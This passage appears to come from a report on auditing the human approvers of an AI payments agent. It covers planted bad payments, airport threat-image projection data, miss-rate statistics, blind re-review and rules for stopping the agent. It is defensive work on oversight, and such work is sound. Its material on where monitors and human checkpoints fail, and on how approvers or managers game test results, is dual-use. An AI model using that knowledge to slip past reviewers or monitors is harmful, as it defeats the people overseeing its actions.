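
Even a complete record of the finance employee's decisions can't show how she would handle a convincing fraud, because she may never have seen one. The company can learn more by planting bad payments in her queue, having someone else decide her past cases again, and checking some of the payments that never reached her.

### Planting a bad payment

A seeded test is a proposal that the company knows is bad and places among real ones to see whether the approver refuses it. A test payment must never go out, even if she approves it. A test for the accounts agent could run like this.

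1. An internal auditor writes the test with help from a fraud specialist. The approvers, the finance director and the team that runs the agent don't see it in advance.
2. The auditor copies a real proposal and changes one detail. A genuine invoice from Northfield Printing might reappear with a different bank account at the bottom and everything else as usual.
3. A colleague who doesn't know the answer reviews the test with as much time as he likes. If he can't find the problem, the auditor rewrites the test, because nobody could fairly expect the approver to find it in six minutes.
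4. The software puts the test into the queue at a random time, on the usual screen.
5. The approver approves, holds or refuses it. The software then tells her that it was a test and shows her the detail that gave it away.

The program that sends money should require a release code for each payment, and the test system should be unable to create one, so that a test proposal stays unpaid even if something breaks. Labelling the proposal "test, do not pay" is riskier, because the money would be sent if a fault dropped the label. As a second barrier, the planted account number can belong to the company itself. The accounting system must never store a planted number, or the agent could later use it for a real payment.

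A careful approver may phone the real Northfield to ask about a change it never requested. The software can end the test when she starts the call, and count the change as caught only if she chose the number in the contract rather than the one on the invoice.

Missing one test is no reason to discipline an approver. Mitchell and colleagues suggest using missed tests to trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. The company should also check how long the queue was and what the screen showed, then re-examine the approver's recent decisions on similar payments. Whatever let the test through may also have let a real fraud through, and some of those payments may not have left the bank yet.

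### Fake weapons in real suitcases

Airports have tested baggage screeners in a similar way for more than twenty years. The software mentioned earlier usually adds weapons to 1% to 4% of the X-rays of real bags. A screener who suspects something presses a button and learns at once whether the software planted it. If so, she examines the bag again without the planted image; otherwise, the bag gets a further search. EU rules require extra training for screeners who catch too few of these images.

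*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners saw at one European airport over four years, along with nearly 1,200 covert tests in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who caught more planted images also did better in the covert tests, with almost 50% higher odds of passing for each standard deviation increase in score. This is good evidence that planted cases measure a real skill. But screeners caught only 79% of the real items, a lower share than of the planted images, so scores on planted images overstate how well screeners detect real threats.

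One likely reason is that many planted images look wrong. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 screeners rate 600 of them. The screeners judged about a third unrealistic. In some, a gun lay on top of a small purse, where no attacker would hide it. The problem affected 65% of images with a weapon among loose items in a tray, but 8% of those with a weapon in a bag.

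It is harder to say whether planted images also make screeners better. Screeners caught a larger share of them over the four years, but there was no comparison group working without planted images. Some screeners may simply have come to recognise the airport's images, although it replaced at least 10% of them each year. Becker and colleagues' laboratory experiments are better evidence that planting helps, mainly when the planted targets resemble the real ones.

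Buser and colleagues also repeat a warning that screeners who only ever find planted weapons may assume a bag is safe once the system tells them its contents weren't planted. The accounts software could cause the same mistake if it answered a refusal with "This was not a test". It should open an investigation of the payment instead.

### How many tests are enough

If the employee missed 5% of bad proposals, her chance of catching 59 in a row would be 0.95 to the 59th power, or 4.8%. So if she catches all 59, the company can be 95% confident that she misses fewer than 5% of bad proposals like those in the tests. With fewer tests, a perfect score would rule out only higher miss rates.

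| Tests | Missed | Estimated miss rate | True miss rate could be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0% | up to 26% |
| 30 | 0 | 0% | up to 10% |
| 59 | 0 | 0% | up to 5% |
| 60 | 6 | 10% | about 4% to 21% |
| 299 | 0 | 0% | up to 1% |

At one test per working day, 60 tests take twelve weeks. By then the company may have updated the agent or hired a new approver, in which case the early results would no longer apply to the current checkpoint. Two tests a day would halve the time. They would make up about 3% of the queue, which is within the range airports use, and add 12 minutes of work a day. The tests should count towards each approver's cap.

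The company can also pool results from both approvers, but the pooled figure can hide a difference between them. Suppose each takes 30 of the 60 tests and one makes all six misses. Her estimated miss rate is 20%, and her colleague's is zero. If they were equally good, all six misses would fall on the same person only about 2% of the time, so the company should look into the difference.

Pooling different kinds of test causes a similar problem. If the 60 tests cover four kinds of error, each kind gets only 15, and an approver who catches all 15 changed bank accounts could still be missing 18% of such changes overall.

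Ranking individuals takes far more data. At the airport, a first indication of which screeners were stronger or weaker took roughly 100 planted images per screener, and more once most screeners were catching over 90%. For decisions with consequences, such as compulsory retraining, Buser and colleagues recommend a stricter standard, which took an average of 214 images per screener. At one test per working day, that would take ten months. Payment tests may need more or fewer, but an approver's score on a dozen tests would mostly reflect luck.

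### Good payments refused

An approver who refuses everything will catch every test, so the company also has to measure the false refusal rate, the share of good proposals the approver turns down. Of the 60 proposals that reach the two approvers each day, 55 are good. Refusing two of those is a rate of 3.6%, which the company could probably accept. Refusing 20 would leave suppliers unpaid and give managers a reason to overrule the approvers.

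Real refusals provide some of this information, because someone has to follow them up anyway and will usually learn whether the payment was sound. But the overall false refusal rate can hide a habit of refusing one kind of request. There are only about four bank-account changes a day, so an approver could refuse all of them, pass every test involving a changed account, and still have a low rate.

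The remedy is to give each bad test a clean twin, a proposal that looks just as unusual but is sound. For instance, a request to change Northfield's account could come with a signed contract amendment confirming the new number. *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026) uses this design to test AI auditors of computer code. Before the main audit began, the researchers settled on 12 pairs of programs, each with one clean program and one with a planted defect, and on the criteria for analysing the results. The defective programs also passed the automatic proof check, so an auditor who trusted that check would have missed every one. An expert needed about five minutes to check each pair, which suggests that reviewing tests in advance need not take long, though writing them takes longer.

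An audit needs to count holds separately from approvals and rejections. Holding a planted payment counts as catching it if the follow-up would have exposed it, but an approver who holds half of all proposals has passed her job to whoever does the follow-up.

### Deciding the same case twice

In a blind re-review, a second person decides a real case again without knowing the first person's decision. The auditor samples past proposals and restores the saved screens, but removes the approver's name, reason and decision. The second reviewer gets plenty of time. When the two disagree, a third person finds out who was right, for example by calling the supplier.

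American laboratories have done something similar for decades. The federal rule that limits how many slides one person may examine also requires laboratories to re-screen at least 10% of the gynaecological cases that a screener has called negative. The sample must include patients with a higher than average risk of cervical cancer, and the laboratory must finish re-screening before it reports the results. A finance department could re-review a sample of each evening's approved payments before they leave the bank, choosing more of those that involve large amounts or new accounts.

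The laboratory check isn't really blind, because a re-screener who receives only negative slides knows what the first person decided and has little reason to expect cancer. The auditor should therefore mix approved and refused payments with a few seeded tests.

Frequent agreement between the two reviewers proves as little as an approver's agreement with the agent. The auditor should look only at the payments that at least one reviewer refused, and check who was right about each.

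Re-review is a slow way to measure the catch rate. If the approvers catch 90% of the five bad proposals they see each day, they approve one bad payment every two days. Re-reviewing a tenth of their approvals would find one of these about every 20 working days. But re-review finds real mistakes, including kinds that nobody would have thought to plant.

Past cases can also show how much workload affects approvers' decisions. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) recommends having people judge old cases with enough time and resources to get them right, then giving the same cases to approvers under a normal workload. If people catch far more problems when they have enough time, the company needs more approvers or fewer proposals, and training alone won't help much.

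Another method tests whether people understand what they approved. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes that independent auditors pick a piece of work at an AI company and question the people responsible for it, who must explain it without help from AI. The finance version could take five minutes. An auditor picks one of last week's approvals and asks the employee why the supplier's account changed and how she knew the new number was right. The questions should come soon after the decision, because people may forget a case they understood, and without notice, so that people who didn't understand it can't study the file beforehand.

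### Payments that no person saw

The approver's score leaves out the 540 payments a day that never reach a person. If six payments a day are bad and approvers see five of them, catching 90% of those five means the whole checkpoint catches only 75% of the bad payments.

The auditor can plant some tests in the approvers' queue and others at the start of the process, where the agent makes its proposals. Comparing the results shows whether the company should fix the filter or the human check. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) proposes a similar test for AI developers, who would place deliberate flaws throughout their agents' work and count how many get past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers.

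The random checks of unreviewed payments suggested earlier are still necessary, because the filter may handle planted cases better than real ones. If an auditor checks 299 unreviewed payments and finds nothing wrong, the error rate is probably below 1%, but 1% of 540 is still more than five bad payments a day, about as many as reach the approvers. To show that the rate is no higher than the one in 540 the example assumes, the auditor would need about 1,600 clean checks, which would take nearly eight months at ten a day.

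### Measures that mislead on their own

Most companies already have figures on how often approvers approve or refuse requests and how long they take. None of these figures proves much by itself, and each is easy to game. An approver can lower her approval rate by refusing some sound payments, then approving them when the agent resubmits them. She can lengthen her recorded review times by leaving requests open, and add refusals by rejecting every invoice with a trivial formal error.

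The figures become useful in combination, especially with results from seeded tests.

| Pattern | Probable explanation |
|---|---|
| Seconds on routine bills, minutes on account changes; tests caught | An experienced approver |
| A few seconds on everything; tests missed | A rubber stamp |
| Many refusals, mostly of good payments; tests caught | An approver who refuses whenever she is unsure |
| Fewer refusals than last quarter; tests still caught | The agent has improved |
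| Fewer refusals than last quarter; more tests missed | The approvers are paying less attention |

Without the tests, the company couldn't tell the last two patterns apart. Mitchell and colleagues list other warning signs, such as review times that don't increase when proposals get more complex, or an approver who stops asking for more information when the stakes rise.

People can game test results too. An approver who has just seen a test can warn her colleague, so the auditor should use each test only once. A finance director who wants good results could ask for easy tests, schedule them for quiet days, or throw out missed tests as unfair. The auditor can prevent most of this by setting the tests, dates and scoring rules in advance and reporting every result.

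### Three objections to planted tests

The approvers may recognise the tests. In the airport study, many planted images looked unrealistic even to screeners who were only rating them. Payment tests should be easier to disguise because the auditor can copy their text and numbers from real proposals. The auditor can also ask approvers afterwards whether they suspected a test, then repeat the calculation without the cases they suspected. A stricter check, closer to the airports' covert tests, is to email the company a fake invoice from outside, so that it passes through the agent like any other. The payment program would have to block the invoice's account number beforehand.

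Planting errors also changes the catch rate it is meant to measure, because people miss more errors when errors are rare, and planting makes them more common. Suppose a real bank-account fraud reaches the approvers once a month. Planting one fraud each working day raises the total to about 22 a month, so the test measures how well approvers catch fraud when they see it almost daily. Pistillo and colleagues likewise expect such tests to overstate how much reviewers catch in practice, because people behave differently when they suspect a test.

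This objection is strong against an annual two-week audit, which would measure approvers only while they are unusually alert. It is much weaker if testing is continuous, because the extra alertness then becomes part of the checkpoint. The company could also vary the number of tests from month to month. If approvers catch a smaller share in months with fewer tests, their performance depends on frequent testing, and cutting back would be a mistake.

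Finally, secret tests may make approvers feel that the company is trying to catch them out. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance. The limits suggested earlier for approval records, such as showing managers only team totals, should apply to test results too. The company should tell approvers that it runs tests, why it runs them, and what happens after a miss, and keep only the timing and content secret. Some airports reward or penalise screeners for their scores, but a finance department would do better not to, because it would have too few results to score people fairly and a bonus would encourage them to hunt for tests.

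Accountability can also make people more careful. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable checked more and showed less automation bias. This supports telling approvers about the tests, but it doesn't support punishing them for individual misses.

### What officials require

Rules that require testing human reviewers are well established outside AI. Besides the European airport rules, Pistillo and colleagues cite two American examples. The Transportation Security Administration projects fictitious weapons onto its screeners' X-ray images, and clinical laboratories must process samples whose results the regulator knows but they don't, or face sanctions.

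For AI agents, officials have so far mostly offered advice. Singapore's voluntary framework for agents recommends regular audits of whether human oversight remains effective. Reid and colleagues, writing for Australia's industry department, give more specific advice: organisations should put known-bad outputs into the approval stream and measure whether reviewers catch them. They also suggest asking reviewers to reconstruct what happened in a finished task and where someone could have stepped in. The department funded the work but hasn't committed to it.

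The EU AI Act's oversight rule covers how high-risk systems are designed, not how many errors their overseers catch. For a large US public company, the auditing rules described earlier may matter sooner. If the company relies on the finance employee's approval to keep errors out of its accounts, its outside auditor may have to test whether that approval works.

Pistillo and colleagues propose that CAISSI, the US government's AI standards centre, develop a reporting standard for decisions that AI developers reserve for people, such as whether to release a model. One measure they suggest is the share of deliberately flawed proposals from AI agents that the responsible people overrule. They work at Apollo Research, which assesses AI companies and could gain business from such a standard. But they identify a real gap. Outside testers have planted failures to see what Anthropic's and OpenAI's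 automated reviewers miss, but Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of the people who handle what the companies' monitors flag. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers doesn't fill that gap, because it measured hired coders, not the company's own safety reviewers.

### Who should audit, and when to stop the agent

The auditor shouldn't report to anyone who benefits when payments go out quickly. That rules out the finance director, the team that runs the agent and the vendor that sold it. Internal audit can do the work if it reports to the board. An outside firm should repeat part of the audit from time to time, since internal auditors depend on the company for their jobs.

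The auditor needs the complete approval records, including saved screens and workloads, as well as the bank statements and the history of changes to the filter's rules. The auditor must also be able to insert tests without a manager's permission, talk to approvers in private, and control the final report. Pistillo and colleagues describe what can happen otherwise. In what they call the most extensive independent assessment of an AI company so far, most of the decisive evidence was blacked out, and one planned check disappeared from the scope midway.

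The agent's payments should stop immediately if an audit finds, for example, a test payment that left the bank, a refused payment that went out anyway, or a payment that differs from the one the employee approved. Each means the checkpoint can't stop an action even when the person does everything right.

The company should set a limit on missed tests before it sees any results. Suppose it can accept a miss rate of 10% but not 30%. It could collect results in blocks of 30 tests, which take three weeks at two a day, and suspend the checkpoint if approvers miss seven or more in a block. Approvers with a true miss rate of 10% would fail a block about 3% of the time, while those with a rate of 30% would fail one about 84% of the time. A company that worries more about fraud than interruptions could choose a lower limit and accept more false alarms.

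If the company suspends the checkpoint, the agent must stop too, so that no payments go out without approval. Staff could process the affected payments by hand while the company fixes the screen, the workload or the training. Bodkin and colleagues propose a similar escalation for AI research. Under their proposal, a team that can't explain its work must pause it until it can, and a team that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release anything and must withdraw affected releases. Teams can appeal, which seems wise when auditors have this much power.

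### Failures an audit can miss

Seeded tests cover only the errors that somebody thought of. An approver might catch all 59 planted duplicates and altered account numbers, then approve a fraud in which a criminal has taken over the supplier's email account and persuaded the supplier's staff to confirm the new number by telephone. The 95% confidence applies only to proposals like those in the tests, and fraudsters have an incentive to use other methods.

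Re-reviewing a random sample of approvals can catch errors that nobody thought to test for, but it will usually miss rare ones. If the agent makes one disastrous proposal a year and the approver lets it through, a 10% sample has a one-in-ten chance of including it. The second reviewer may also be fooled, particularly if both people rely on the same false record.

The auditor can reduce these gaps by asking people who haven't seen the earlier tests to invent new ones, and by basing tests on frauds at other companies. Neither helps with a method that nobody has used yet, so the company also needs limits that work even when everyone is fooled, such as a maximum payment to any newly changed account during its first month.
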